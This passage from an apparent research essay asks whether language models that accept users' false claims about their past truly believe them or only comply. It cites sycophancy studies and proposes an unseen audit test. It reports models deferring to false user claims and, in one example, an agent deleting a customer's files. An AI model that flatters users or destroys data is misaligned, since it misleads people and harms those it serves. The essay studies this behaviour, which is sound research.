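An investigator who asks a model about its past also has to decide what "you" refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on five meanings of "I", among them the model's weights, a single running instance and the whole family of related models. If an agent deleted a customer's files last week, the correct answer to "have you ever deleted a customer's files?" is yes for the weights it ran on but no for an instance that started this morning. Naming the conversation and the date in the question avoids the ambiguity.

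### Going along or believing

Someone who repeats a false account may believe it or may only be going along with it, and the remedy depends on which. A reviewer who noticed an error and said nothing needs a safe way to object, but one whose memory has changed needs an independent record.

Psychologists have not fully separated false memory from compliance in people. *False memories in forensic psychology* describes measures that later researchers added to the standard experiment, such as asking people how confident they are or whether they truly remember a detail or only know it. But a participant who wants to please the experimenter can adjust those answers too. In *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, misled people accepted 41% of the suggested details and only 9% of other false ones, so they were not just saying yes to everything. Activity in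 the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, also predicted their false memories. That suggests more than compliance, though the link could partly reflect how well people remembered the misleading text.

For models, "belief" can only mean that a false claim keeps guiding answers and actions when agreement brings no advantage. Shapira and colleagues told models that only correctness counted, and that either the user or only a private grader would see their answer. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. When the researchers disabled a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Both results are evidence against the idea that models give way only to please whoever is reading. But a model that learned to defer in training could keep deferring when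 no user is watching, and the researchers say they can't directly establish what a model "thinks".

Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. Wang, Li and colleagues looked at which answer Llama 3.1 8B favoured at each layer. When the prompt contained no user opinion, the model developed a preference for the right answer in the middle and later layers. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, that preference never became strong. The researchers conclude that sycophancy is more than a surface effect, but a model preparing to go along with the user might show the same pattern. *BrokenMath* (2025) found that the small model Qwen3-4B would try to prove false theorems when asked. It also tried to prove the opposite in 97.7% of cases when asked to. The instruction determined what the model attempted, but a student who believed a theorem might also try to disprove it if a teacher asked.

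A more decisive test would remove any reason to agree and make the true and false versions lead to different actions. Suppose a model chooses restaurant B, a user says it chose A, and the model accepts this. In a separate copy of the conversation, a program that the user can't see then asks the model to record its first choice for an audit, and warns that the user's messages may contain errors. If the model records B, it was only agreeing with the user. If it still records A, and does so much more often than models that nobody misled, the false claim has replaced the true one in its reports about itself. In a human version, a second experimenter who did not know about the swap could wait until the first had left, then pay people for correctly identifying their original choice. Those who had only been polite would point to the option they really chose, and those who had come to believe the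 false version would still point to the other one.
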